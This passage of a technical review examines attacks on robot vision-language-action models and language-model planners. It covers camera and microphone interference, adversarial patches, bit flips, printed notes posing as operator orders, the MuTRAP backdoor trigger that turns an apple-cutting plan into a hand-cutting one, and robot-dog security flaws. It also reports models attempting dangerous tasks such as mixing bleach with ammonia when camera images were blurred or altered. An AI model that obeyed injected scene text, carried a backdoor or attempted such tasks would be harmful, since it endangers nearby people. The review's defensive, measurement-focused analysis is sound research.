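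The hardware tests consisted of ten trials per condition on a Franka arm with two cameras and a microphone. The simulation figures below are averages over LIBERO's four suites, with camera interference at its strongest setting.

| Interference | π0, simulated | π0, real | OpenVLA-OFT, simulated | OpenVLA-OFT, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 10/10 | 97% | 8/10 |
| Laser blinding | 53% | 0/10 | 48% | 0/10 |
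| Projected light | 91% | 1/10 | 93% | 1/10 |
| Coloured stripes from a laser | 76% | 3/10 | 83% | 0/10 |
| Coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference | 93% | 6/10 | 96% | 0/10 |
| Wrongly joined frames | 76% | 0/10 | 66% | 0/10 |
| Blur from ultrasound | 61% | 1/10 | 45% | 0/10 |
| Instruction drowned out | 18% | 0/10 | 62% | 7/10 |
| False instruction added | 78% | 9/10 | 2% | 0/10 |

The camera attacks did far more damage on the real arm than in simulation, so the "strong alignment" between simulation and hardware that Lu and colleagues describe holds for the microphone attacks but not for the camera attacks. The cause is unclear. The real robot had a different task, moving a block, and the team had fine-tuned its models on only an hour of recordings, so the models may have been more fragile even before the attacks. The simulation, which added a pattern to a clean image, may also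 have understated the effect of projected light, because a real camera may darken the rest of the scene to compensate.

In the physical trials that failed, the gripper opened and dropped objects, the arm hit things or picked up the wrong item, or the run ended in erratic movement.

As a defence, the team retrained the models on data in which 30% of the examples contained camera interference. Under medium blur, OpenVLA's average success rate rose from almost zero to 44%, and OpenVLA-OFT's from 68% to 97%. For wrongly joined frames, OpenVLA improved only from 4% to 16%. Retraining lowered each model's success rate without interference by at most three percentage points. But the team tested the defence only on the six kinds of interference used in training, and only in simulation, where most camera attacks had been much weaker than on physical robots.

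### Printed patterns with a clean baseline

Wang and colleagues' first physical patch trial, in 2024, had no clean baseline, but newer trials have one. To test the attack that needs only a task's first frames, Wang and colleagues mounted an 18-centimetre print facing the camera of a robot arm running OpenVLA. In 50 trials per condition, the success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another.

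Wang, Li and Xu tested their visual-proprioceptive check on a WidowX arm, also with OpenVLA. The arm put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 clean trials and in 5 of 20 with a UPA-RFAS patch in view. With the defence running, it succeeded in 16 of 20 attacked trials, and the check detected the patch every time. Both teams compared trials with a patch only to trials without one, so neither controlled for the effect of a random print.

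Showing that one attack works better than another is harder. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) used a printed patch to make an SO-101 arm pick up a watch instead of a toy bee. The new method worked in 8 of 15 trials and an older method in 4 of 15. If the two methods were equally effective, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

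### Failure and recovery on a cheap arm

*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (Yu and Qiu, 2026) measures how often a low-cost arm fails when nobody interferes with it. Yu and Qiu fine-tuned three VLA models and ACT, an imitation model without a vision-language backbone, on 100 demonstrations per task. Each model attempted each task 20 times. The study counted a recovery when the robot returned to a valid state after a mistake and continued without help.

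| Model | Move a pen | Sort by colour | Pack snacks | Put a pen in a holder | Average | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 95% | 10% | 55% | 65% | 56.3% | 8 of 26 |
| Wall-X | 95% | 0% | 30% | 80% | 51.3% | 8 of 39 |
| ACT | 75% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 33.8% | 2 of 31 |
| SmolVLA | 70% | 5% | 10% | 45% | 32.5% | 1 of 31 |

π0.5 completed 97% of its clean LIBERO attempts in Chen and colleagues' tests, so an average of 56% is a sharp reminder of how much the robot and task matter. An attack trial on colour sorting would reveal almost nothing, because these models fail at it anyway.

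The recovery rates are based on few events. π0.5's true rate could be from about 14% to 52%, which overlaps with Wall-X's range. Its lead over SmolVLA, however, is unlikely to be due to chance. π0.5's recovery also varied widely by task, from 6 of 12 mistakes while packing to none of 8 while sorting.

Yu and Qiu conclude that unstable execution, such as poor grasps and repeated movements, is the main source of failure, but their data support this less clearly than they suggest. They say they assigned one main cause to each failed trial, but the percentages for ACT add up to 300%, so they must have assigned several to most trials.

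### Whether simulation ranks models correctly

A developer choosing between models needs a simulator to put them in the right order. Spearman's rank correlation measures this. For $n$ models,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s rank in simulation and its rank on the robot. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. Pearson's $r$ measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Neither detects a constant error. If three models score 90%, 80% and 70% in simulation but 60%, 50% and 40% on the robot, both measures equal 1.

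The results vary widely. Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, built a detailed simulation of a real SO-101 set-up that ranked five systems (four VLA models and a language-model agent) in the same order as the real tests. *DREAM* (2026) also reproduced the real ranking, but for only three policies. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) found weak agreement across nine models, especially on tasks that required precise alignment or complex contact. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with a real robot, using five VLA models and 1,115 physical trials.

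| Study | Policies | Agreement on ranking or relative scores | Error in simulated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hickok | 5 | ρ = 1.00 | 9 to 31 points too high |
| Jain and colleagues | 4 | r = 0.90 on average, 0.81 at worst | – |
| *DREAM* | 3 | r = 0.98 and 0.99 | Mostly 7 to 14 points too low |
| *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* | 9 | ρ = 0.18 to 0.58 | Generally too high |
| *A Practical Recipe* | 5 | ρ = 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70 for the three simulators | – |
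| Zhou and colleagues | 5 | ρ = 0.40, or 0.97 after a physics repair | – |

These correlations are rough because they compare only five models. Swapping two adjacent models in one ranking lowers ρ from 1 to 0.9, and a random ranking would give a ρ of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

In the comparison by Jain and colleagues, LIBERO scores were a poor predictor of performance on the real robot. Nearly all their policies scored between 90% and 95% on LIBERO, but their real-robot performance ranged from poor to good. Clean LIBERO scores are therefore little help in choosing a model for a real arm.

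A simulator can also be reliable for one kind of disturbance but not another. In *A Practical Recipe*, the simulator VLA-Arena ranked the models perfectly under changed instructions (ρ = 1.0) but no better than chance under visual changes (ρ = 0). On the real robot, unfamiliar objects reduced performance the most, followed by changes in layout. Among the simulators, only REALM reproduced that order. Briefly fine-tuning the models on REALM's scenes raised its average ρ from 0.70 to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the models' simulated weaknesses matched their real ones less well than with no fine-tuning.

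Zhou and colleagues' repair shows how much a physics fault can distort a ranking. The faulty contacts were concentrated in five RoboTwin tasks with baskets or bowls. Yang and colleagues' 13 tasks include none of these five, so the fault probably had little effect on the results for the patterned ball.

Open-loop scores, which measure a model's error on recorded actions, are an even worse guide to performance on a real robot. *AutoEval* found that models with smaller errors tended to do worse on the real robot.

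### Whether simulation gets the failure rate right

Even a correct ranking isn't enough for an operator to work out how often the robot will fail. Hickok's simulator overestimated real performance and *DREAM*'s underestimated it, so no standard correction can turn a simulated score into a real one. Even when Hickok matched individual attempts, simulated and real outcomes agreed only 56% to 91% of the time, depending on the policy.

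*R2S-Eval* (2026) reports an average difference of 2.1 points between simulated and real success rates for six VLA models after calibrating its simulator. With 20 real trials per task, chance alone would make the average gap larger than five points for success rates between 10% and 90%, so either most rates were near 0% or 100%, or the simulator was calibrated on the same trials it was later compared with.

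Simulation predicts safety violations on a real robot much less well than it predicts task success. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three fine-tuned models in simulation and on a Franka arm, with 30 trials in each of 12 matched conditions. It recorded separately whether the robot finished the task and whether it broke a safety rule during the attempt. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for task success but 0.09 for violations.

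The clearest gap between simulated and real results was in a cluttered scene where the team had changed the target object's appearance or moved the objects. The three models broke the safety rule in none of 90 simulated trials and in 53 of 90 real ones. Some of the gap may exist because a program judged the simulated runs, a person judged the real ones, and the scenes matched only approximately, but it is too large to ignore. A developer who relied on the simulator would have judged all three models safe in that scene.

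### Attacks in simulation and on hardware

None of these ranking studies included an attack, so their correlations apply only to ordinary conditions and disturbances. The evidence on attacks comes from studies that tried the same attack in simulation and on real robots. The patterned ball ruined a similar share of tasks in both, and 100 chosen bit flips stopped a real arm in all 20 trials, much as they had in simulation. The camera interference in *Phantom Menace*, however, was far more damaging on hardware. A low attack success rate in simulation is therefore poor evidence that a real robot will resist the same attack.

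Physical trials can reveal whether a signal gets through a particular lens or microphone, and what the arm hits when it goes wrong. But some hazards are too dangerous to stage. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) used a video-generating model to predict how robots would behave in risky scenes. In one predicted scene, the robot reached for a red block and touched a person's hand. The researchers rebuilt the scenes with props and saw the predicted unsafe behaviour on the real robot, though they warn that props can't fully represent the real hazard.

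### What 20 or 100 trials leave uncertain

If a robot completes 16 of 20 trials, as the WidowX arm did with its defence running, its true success rate could be from about 56% to 94%. If an attack fails 20 times out of 20, it could still work up to 17% of the time. After 100 failures out of 100, that limit falls to 3.6%. At that rate, a robot that picks up 1,000 items a day could still have 36 successful attacks a day.

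These ranges also assume that the trials represent the robot's future work. A hundred runs with one print under one lamp mostly show how the robot behaves in that set-up. Hickok notes that motor offsets differ between SO-101 arms, and that one facility running many of these arms found a misaligned camera and objects that had worn down during testing.

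## Evidence from commercial robots and language-model planners

Much of the publicised evidence on robot security concerns general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude, which plan a task or call ready-made robot functions. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists attacks on such systems separately from attacks on VLA models, but headlines about "AI robots" cover both. Unlike a planner, which can read a sign, explain its decision and refuse an order, a VLA model trained only to produce movements can't refuse and may ignore the sign.

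Results on planners still matter for VLA robots, because many commercial systems, such as Gemini Robotics 2, contain both a language-model planner and a VLA model. Anthropic found that general models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. An attacker who manipulates the planner can make it send the VLA model an ordinary-looking instruction, which the VLA model then carries out.

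### Hazardous tasks with blurred and altered images

In November 2026, the American robot-testing company Robocurve published RoboSpoof, a study of whether five general models would refuse dangerous tasks. Each model controlled a real two-armed robot and received images from three cameras. The tasks were to stab an object that was really a baby doll, put a power socket in water, pour water into a toaster, mix bleach with ammonia, and make someone a drink from a bleach bottle (Antipov, 2026, *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож*). The containers were empty and the socket had no power.

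Each model received each task 12 times under each of three image conditions, for 900 trials in total. The table gives the share of trials in which the model tried to do the task.

| Camera images | Gemini 4 Argon | The other four models | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Not reported | Not reported | 27% (81 of 300) |
| Blurred | 45% | 97–100% | 88% (263 of 300) |
| Altered to look harmless | 85% | 100% | 97% (291 of 300) |

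In the altered images, the doll became an apple, the toaster became a pot, and the chemicals had soft-drink labels. A model given an image of an apple and an order to stab it has no reason to refuse. The 97% result therefore shows that a model's judgement depends on its camera images, and better refusal training wouldn't help much. An attacker would need control of the camera feed.

The results with blurred images are more worrying, because a dirty lens could have the same effect. The models could no longer identify the objects, but in most trials they attempted the task anyway. A separate AI model judged the trials and nobody checked where the objects ended up, so the percentages measure attempts rather than completed harm.

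Robocurve's RoboHarm study had found far fewer refusals in September. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra attempted 158 of 160 trials on four hazardous tasks with unaltered images. On a fifth task, stabbing a doll, Fable refused every time. Both models were also among the five tested in RoboSpoof, which together attempted only 27% of trials with the original images.

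One likely reason is that RoboSpoof's models were instructed not to carry out harmful tasks, according to Arab 48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026), whereas RoboHarm's models were simply asked to act. But the studies also used different tasks and judges, so the effect of the safety instructions alone is unknown.

RoboHarm included a VLA model, MolmoAct2 from the research institute Ai2. The model attempted 71 of 100 trials and completed six. It cannot refuse in words, so its failures can't be read as safety decisions, as Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* points out. Eight days earlier, MolmoAct2 completed none of 100 trials on another Robocurve benchmark, which suggests that it mostly lacked skill. Giving it a harmless task of similar difficulty in each scene would help separate inability from caution.

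RoboSpoof's refusal rates probably don't apply to VLA models like MolmoAct2, which don't refuse tasks. The underlying problem probably does apply, because blur can hide a hazard from any model that relies on the camera. But blur could also make a VLA model look safer. In LIBERO-MOR, π0.5 completed almost no tasks under strong motion blur, so it would probably fail at a dangerous task too. Testers should therefore record what the arm did and not count every incomplete dangerous task as safe behavior.

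Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues for protection that works even when the model is wrong, such as zones around people that the robot's arms can't enter and a physical emergency brake. These zones, like the distance-based filters described earlier, wouldn't stop a robot from mixing bleach with ammonia.

### Notes that pose as orders

The printed-note experiments test the prediction that a model may treat words in the scene as orders. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a table with plastic fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets. They gave each photograph to a vision-language model with a command, such as to put a fruit in the blue basket. The model wrote a plan, but no robot arm carried it out.

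The team at the Singapore University of Technology and Design tested 20 misleading notes and one harmless note, with three table layouts and three versions of the command. They ran each combination ten times on each of three models, for 5,670 trials. They counted an attack as successful only if the plan contained what was requested in the note, a stricter standard than counting every wrong plan. The harmless note, a matched control, never caused such an error.

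The attack's success depended heavily on how the notes were worded. Ordinary-looking basket labels never worked. Notes that claimed to come from an operator, the control system or a safety authority worked in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, depending on the command. Notes that rewrote the sorting rule worked only when the operator's command stated a rule, so including that detail gave the attacker another instruction to overwrite.

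| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Share obeyed when the model mentioned the note | About 77% | About 58% | About 21% |
| Attack success after telling the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Attack success after a second check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Attack success after masking all text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

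The second row follows from the paper's other figures. Samarakoon and colleagues attribute Qwen's low rate to inattention and write that it obeyed every time it mentioned a note. But their figures imply that Qwen mentioned and rejected a note in about 345 trials and obeyed a note in 90. Qwen mentioned the notes less often than the other models did, but it rejected them more often when it mentioned them. A keyword search classified the explanations, so these shares are approximate.

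The evidence is also less varied than the number of trials suggests. Each model faced 180 different attack combinations, each repeated ten times, but the team set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so the repeats are nearly identical. Two of the three models were also already old by August 2026.

Masking text worked every time, but it would also hide a medicine label that the robot needs to read. Samarakoon and colleagues leave attacks designed to evade these defences to future work. An adaptive attack might use lettering that the text detector misses but the planner can still read.

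These results should carry over to robots in which a similar model writes instructions for a VLA model, but they are weaker evidence about a VLA model working alone. π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT behaved almost the same when researchers contradicted their spoken or typed instructions, so a note may well have little effect on them too. A test on such a model should record both whether the robot follows the note and whether it fails its task.

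### Signs designed for cars and drones

CHAI, an attack method from UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University, optimises the sign by first searching for effective words, then adjusting features such as colour, size and position. The attacker needs to see how the model responds but doesn't need its weights.

The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports tests in which signs made a model choose an unsafe roof for a drone's emergency landing 68.1% of the time. The rate was 92% in a closed-loop simulation, where the drone acted on the model's decisions. Attacks on DriveLM, a driving system that answers questions about a scene, succeeded 81.8% of the time. In one case, DriveLM chose to turn left while pedestrians were crossing, even though it had recognised them.

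DCOD's *Pirater une voiture autonome par injection de prompt visuel* (2026) reports that the attack had a success rate of over 87% in trials with a small robotic car. DCOD also says the signs worked in rain, but UC Santa Cruz (2026) lists heavy rain among the conditions still to be tested and confirms only that the attack worked in different lighting.

The car trials show that printed words can change a robot's route when seen through a real camera. That should apply to any robot whose planner reads text in its surroundings. The success rates probably won't transfer to a robot arm, because choosing the wrong roof takes one decision, while moving a bowl to the wrong place takes a long series of coordinated movements. If a separate VLA model supplies those movements, though, one wrong decision by the planner may be enough.

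Text can also slow a planner down. Help Net Security's *An AI overthinking attack can tie a robot up* (2026) describes signs that researchers at Michigan Technological University designed to cause long chains of reasoning. The largest slowdown was nearly sevenfold, on a model closely related to the one used to design the signs. Random paragraphs had almost no effect. A flow-matching head usually runs a fixed number of denoising steps, so a sign shouldn't delay it this way. But a VLA model that writes out its reasoning could be vulnerable. In a combined system, the arm might also continue with an outdated subtask while the planner is still reasoning.

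*Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) studies how misleading printed words affect a simulated household robot that uses CLIP to recognise objects. The words can mislead the robot without giving an order, because CLIP can mistake an object for whatever its label names. This weakness is more likely to carry over to VLA models with CLIP-style encoders, although later training may change how much the text affects their movements.

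### MuTRAP, a backdoor in the planner

At IROS 2026, a robotics conference, researchers from Binghamton University presented MuTRAP, an attack that plants a backdoor in a language-model planner. Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* describes a demonstration in which a short trigger word at the end of a request changed the plan's last step from cutting an apple to cutting a hand. The robot then moved a plastic knife to a plastic hand. The team's defence, PROTEA, uses another language model to check each step against the steps before it.

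VLA developers also build on models from other companies, so they face the same supply-chain risk. PROTEA doesn't work as a defence for end-to-end models, because it needs a readable plan. It may not be clear from an end-to-end model's movements that the knife is heading for the hand until the knife is already close.

### Getting into the robot's computer

Commercial robots also have ordinary computer-security flaws. In 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that Unitree's Go1 robot dog came with an undocumented remote-access service. Anyone with the right key could use it to take control of robots that were online.

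Later that year, they disclosed UniPwn, a flaw in the Bluetooth function that connects several Unitree quadrupeds and humanoids to Wi-Fi. An attacker within radio range could gain full control of a robot's computer, and a compromised robot could then attack others nearby. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), Víctor Mayoral-Vilches found that Unitree's G1 humanoid kept sending data about its condition to outside servers.

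None of these findings depends on a VLA model, but they apply to any model that runs on the same computer. An intruder with full control of that computer could replace camera images, rewrite instructions, change the weights or send motor commands directly.

Copying the weights may be more useful to a patient attacker, because it makes white-box attacks possible on a model whose weights were secret. Hosting the model in the cloud prevents attackers from stealing the weights from the robot, but an intruder on the robot can still change the images it sends and the commands it receives.

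Telemetry, the data a robot sends back about its work, could help an attacker in the same way if it includes camera images. With access to the model's weights, Wang and colleagues needed only about 30 frames to tailor an adversarial patch to one task. If a robot accepts new model files without checking who signed them, anyone who controls the update server can also install a backdoored version.

Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS), software that passes messages between cameras, models and motors. Samarakoon and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ROS can accept unauthenticated programs and injected messages. On a robot with this weakness, an attacker who reaches the internal network could send false joint readings to the model or false commands to the motors without having full control of the computer.

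Robots can remain in use with these flaws for years unless owners install fixes. The US restricted imports of new humanoid and quadruped models in July 2026, but ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck* reports that a Unitree salesperson said the company already had licences for all its current models.

### The record of robots in service

Researchers staged every attack described so far. It is much harder to establish how often anyone has attacked a VLA robot in commercial use, because these robots have been on the market for only a short time and there aren't yet many of them.

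An attack can also look like an ordinary failure. In Yu and Qiu's trials, π0.5 failed 44% of attempts with no attacker present, so an operator would have little reason to investigate another dropped pen. A log that records only success or failure can't be used to tell later whether an attack occurred. Investigators would need the camera images, the instruction, the commands and a way to identify the exact weights. Public evidence may also be scarce because companies may prefer not to publicise an attack. Court cases can't yet provide it either, since product-liability law is untested in such situations, according to the Oxford Martin School article.

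A simple calculation shows how little a clean record proves. Suppose a fleet works for $n$ robot-years without a recognised attack, and operators recognise a share $r$ of attacks. If attacks occur independently at a constant rate, the highest rate consistent with that record at 95% confidence is about

$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{3}{nr}$$

For 100 robots over one year, the limit is 0.03 attacks per robot per year if operators recognise every attack. If they recognise one in ten, the limit is 0.3, or 300 attacks a year in a fleet of 1,000. Even this may be too low, because attacks don't arrive at a constant rate. One published method that works on a popular model could put every robot running that model at risk at the same time.

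## What each robustness metric reveals and misses

Field records can't yet show how safe VLA robots are, so developers have to rely on tests. Each test reduces the robot's behavior to a number, and two teams watching the same robot can report very different numbers because they count different things.

### Failure rate, retained success and attack success

Let $S_{\text{clean}}$ be the success rate without a disturbance and $S_{\text{dist}}$ the success rate with one. Then

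$$\text{failure rate} = 1 - S_{\text{dist}}, \qquad \text{retained success} = \frac{S_{\text{dist}}}{S_{\text{clean}}}$$

If a robot completes 80% of tasks normally and 40% with a patch in view, its failure rate under attack is 60% and its retained success is 50%. Retained success corrects for tasks the robot would have failed anyway, but it is unreliable when clean success is low. A robot that succeeds in two of 20 clean trials and one of 20 attacked trials also has 50% retained success, even though the results differ by only one trial.

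"Attack success rate" has two meanings. Li and colleagues define it as the share of attempts in which the attack produces the unsafe or incorrect behaviour it was meant to cause:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{successful attacks}}{\text{attempted attacks}}$$

Other papers, including Tae and Lee's, use "attack success rate" to mean one minus retained success, which Li and colleagues call the performance drop rate. In the example, that rate is 50%. If attack success rate instead means the share of attempts in which the robot does what the attacker wanted, and the robot picked up a knife as intended in 5% of attempts, the rate is 5%.

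Both figures include the harm done by having any patch in view. A matched control separates out the effect of the pattern:

$$\text{effect of the pattern} = \frac{S_{\text{control}} - S_{\text{attack}}}{S_{\text{clean}}}$$

If a random patch cuts success from 80% to 60% and an optimised patch cuts it to 40%, the optimised pattern accounts for 25 of the 50 percentage points in the performance drop rate.

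### The attack budget at collapse

Another way to measure robustness is to find how much an attacker has to change before the robot stops working:

$$K^* = \min\{K : S(K) \le s_{\min}\}$$

$K$ is the attack budget, such as the number of altered bits, $S(K)$ is the success rate at that budget, and $s_{\min}$ is the success rate that counts as collapse, often zero. An experiment can only give an upper limit on the true $K^*$, the smallest budget that causes collapse, because a better search may find a smaller change that works, as happened with π0 in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

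The result also depends on where the tester sets $s_{\min}$. When Gao and colleagues repeated the 100-flip attack on π0 with five different search directions, successes fell from 18 of 30 to between 2 and 8. Under the strictest definition, which requires zero successes, none of the five attacks caused a collapse, even though the robot failed most of its tasks.

Measuring task success at several numbers of bit flips is more informative than measuring it at just one, because a robot can become unreliable well before it fails every task. π0.5 completed 93.3% of tasks with intact weights, 66.7% after 30 selected flips, 30% after 100 and none after 300. On one task in SimplerEnv, a different simulator, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 58.3% to 12.5% after three flips but reached zero only after ten.

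### Why command errors don't predict failure

Wang and colleagues introduced normalized action discrepancy (NAD) to measure how far an attack pushes the robot's commands from the correct ones. It divides each error by the largest error possible for that value:

$$\text{NAD} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} \frac{|\hat{a}_i - a_i|}{\max\big(|a_i - a_i^{\min}|,\; |a_i - a_i^{\max}|\big)}$$

$I$ is the set of command values under attack, $a_i$ is the correct value, $\hat{a}_i$ is the model's output, and $a_i^{\min}$ and $a_i^{\max}$ are the lowest and highest values the command can take. Suppose the range is −1 to 1, the correct value is 0.2 and the model outputs −0.1. The error is 0.3 and the largest possible error is 1.2, so the NAD for that value is 25%.

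The table sets NAD beside the average failure rate across LIBERO's four suites.

| Patch made from | Goal of the patch | Position axes attacked | NAD | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO recordings | Any wrong bin | One | 14.1% | 99.8% |
| LIBERO recordings | Any wrong bin | Three | 11.4% | 99.5% |
| LIBERO recordings | Largest error | One | 21.0% | 99.8% |
| LIBERO recordings | Largest error | Three | 17.9% | 100% |
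| LIBERO recordings | Wrong direction | Three | 14.5% | 89.7% |
| Real-robot recordings | Largest error | One | 32.6% | 96.8% |
| Real-robot recordings | Largest error | Three | 27.7% | 100% |
| Real-robot recordings | Wrong direction | Three | 26.9% | 70.7% |

The failure rate was 99.8% at a NAD of 14.1%, but only 70.7% at a NAD of 26.9%. Part of this mismatch comes from how the two metrics were measured. All the failure rates come from LIBERO, whereas the real-robot rows generally have higher NAD, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of the real-robot recordings.

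The mismatch remains when the recordings and the axes are the same. Among the three-axis patches made from LIBERO recordings, the one with the lowest NAD (11.4%) caused more failures than the one with 14.5%. Two of the patches made from real-robot recordings had almost equal NADs, 27.7% and 26.9%, but their failure rates differed by 29 percentage points.

One possible reason is that NAD ignores the direction of an error. Suppose ten delta commands are each wrong by 2 millimetres. If the errors alternate between left and right, they cancel and the hand ends on target. If they all point left, the hand ends 2 centimetres away and may miss the block. NAD is the same in both cases. Comparing the net error with the total error separates them:

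$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\big\lVert \sum_t e_t \big\rVert}{\sum_t \lVert e_t \rVert}$$

Here $e_t$ is the position error in the command at step $t$. The ratio is 0 when the errors cancel and 1 when they all point the same way. Timing also matters, since a gripper that opens once at the wrong moment can drop a block but barely change the average error over 200 steps. We can't tell from Wang and colleagues' results whether the direction or the timing of the errors explains their table.

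The bit-flip experiments used a different measure, the average distance between the corrupted and clean commands. OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO-Spatial fell to zero at a mean deviation of 0.105. That deviation would look smaller as a NAD than as a share of the typical command, because ordinary commands use only part of the available range. The measure also failed to predict which of two flow-matching models was easier to break. Gao and colleagues estimated that each flip disturbed π0.5's commands more than π0's, yet π0.5 needed more flips to collapse.

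### What open-loop tests are good for

NAD and the bit-flip deviation are open-loop scores, calculated on recorded frames. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) points out that such a test assumes the robot never leaves the states in the data, so it can't show how errors compound.

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared open-loop errors with success in 930 trials on a real SO-101 arm. Among five kinds of model trained on 200 demonstrations, those with lower errors tended to do worse on the robot (ρ = +0.90 between error and success). The model with the lowest error, a Diffusion Policy without a vision-language backbone, succeeded in 3 of 110 trials. In 96% of its trials, the arm never left its resting pose. The held-out demonstrations couldn't reveal this failure because the human operator had always moved the arm.

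The ranking is partly unfair, since Cowling measured errors over 24 commands for Diffusion Policy and up to 100 for other models. But SmolVLA and π0.5 were both scored over 50 commands, with almost equal errors of 4.98 and 5.11. Their success rates were 38% and 73% across all trials, and 71% and 73% in trials where the arm started moving. The open-loop score was a good guide to how well the two models performed once the arm started moving, but not to how often it started.

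*WorldToken* (2026) found that lower error generally went with higher success across 50 simulated policies, but small differences in error did not rank them reliably. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that models that looked stable on recordings drifted or stalled when they controlled a real UR5 arm.

Open-loop tests are useful for diagnosis. If changing one input in a recording produces a large change in the command, the model responds to that input, and the tester has learned this in seconds without putting anyone at risk. The same test can show whether a fault affects the gripper or the arm. Certifying that the robot is safe requires closed-loop trials, because even when the command changes only slightly, the recording may not include the state in which that change matters.

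### Failure is not the same as harm

Closed-loop trials still need more than a success rate, which counts a harmless stop and a blow to a person alike. The safety violation rate counts dangerous runs separately:

$$\text{safety violation rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{run } i \text{ breaks a safety rule at least once}\big]$$

The formula in Li and colleagues' survey checks each action against a list of unsafe ones. But the same movement can be safe in one scene and dangerous in another, so testers need to record positions and contacts as well as commands.

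The survey also defines a collision rate, the number of collisions divided by the number of time steps, averaged over runs. One collision in 100 steps gives 1%. If the robot then freezes for another 400 steps, the rate falls to 0.2%, although the collision was just as serious. Measuring the share of runs with a collision avoids this problem, but it treats a light touch the same as a hard blow.

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a simulated benchmark of 60 tasks that test physical safety. Depending on the task, the robot must grasp objects by suitable parts, work beside a simulated person, reach around clutter, or avoid a hand that is holding something. In some tasks the obstacles move. The simulator ends the run and counts it as a failure at the first forbidden contact or the first use of excessive gripper force on a delicate object.

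In the tasks with stationary clutter, π0.5 succeeded in 58.0% of runs and collided in 2.7%, so collisions made up only about 6% of its failures. Failed runs in the benchmark often involved no contact. Instead, the arm ran out of time, got stuck in an awkward position or went for the wrong object.

When the researchers changed the layout of the objects, π0.5's success rate fell only slightly, to 56.3%, but its collision rate more than doubled, to 6.3%. A test that measured only success would have missed that increase. The percentages are consistent with 300 runs per condition, which would mean 8 collisions before the change and 19 after. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 20 comparisons, and this was the largest increase among six kinds of change, so the result is only suggestive. A measure of how smoothly the arm moved hardly changed, so it can't replace counting collisions.

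OpenVLA-OFT had a lower success rate with moving clutter than with still clutter (41.3% vs. 65.3%), while π0.5 had a higher one (62.7% vs. 58.0%). The still and moving sets contain different tasks, so these differences don't isolate the effect of motion. The benchmark also doesn't fully capture hardware delays, which would give a real robot less time to react to a moving hand.

On the hardest hand-avoidance tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of runs and collided in 10.0%. A conventional motion planner with privileged information about the scene succeeded in 87% and never collided. Most of these tasks can therefore be completed safely, and the collisions reflect a weakness of the model.

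LIBERO-Safety counts a run as successful only if it has no violations. Reporting four outcomes separately would be more informative: safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. A model that finishes the job after brushing someone's hand needs a different fix from one that hits the hand and drops the object.

### Attacks that stop the robot

A low violation rate means little without a success rate, because a robot that never moves will never collide with anything. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks designed to make a model stop acting, whatever instruction it receives. The attacker needs the model's weights and control of the camera image, but doesn't need to know the instruction.

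The attack could change each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels. It worked on 95.4% of images for OpenVLA, 73.3% for SpatialVLA and 59.8% for a model that the paper calls π0, an average of 76.2%. Random noise worked on 8.3% of images for OpenVLA and none for the other two. For SpatialVLA, an attack limited to one brightness level had almost no effect, while a limit of eight gave an average success rate above 95%.

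These figures count images, not tasks. The researchers checked how the model responded to altered images but did not measure how long a robot would stay still during a task. They argue that the altered image should continue to work because a stopped arm keeps the camera's view fixed. That is plausible in a still scene, but moving people and changing light would change what the camera sees.

The attack works by triggering a token that ends the action sequence or means "do nothing". The flow-matching version of π0 has no such token, so the tested model was probably the token-based π0-FAST. Applying the result to flow-matching heads would require a new test.

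Robots can also freeze without an attacker. SmolVLA's arm never left its resting pose in 47% of Cowling's trials, so a test for freezing attacks needs a baseline without the attack, run from the same starting pose.

Stopping is often the safest response when a person comes close, but it is much less safe if the gripper has closed on someone's finger or if a wheel loader stops in the path of a truck. The tester should record what the robot was holding or pressing against when it stopped, and whether a person could free it.

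### Force, speed and lasting effects

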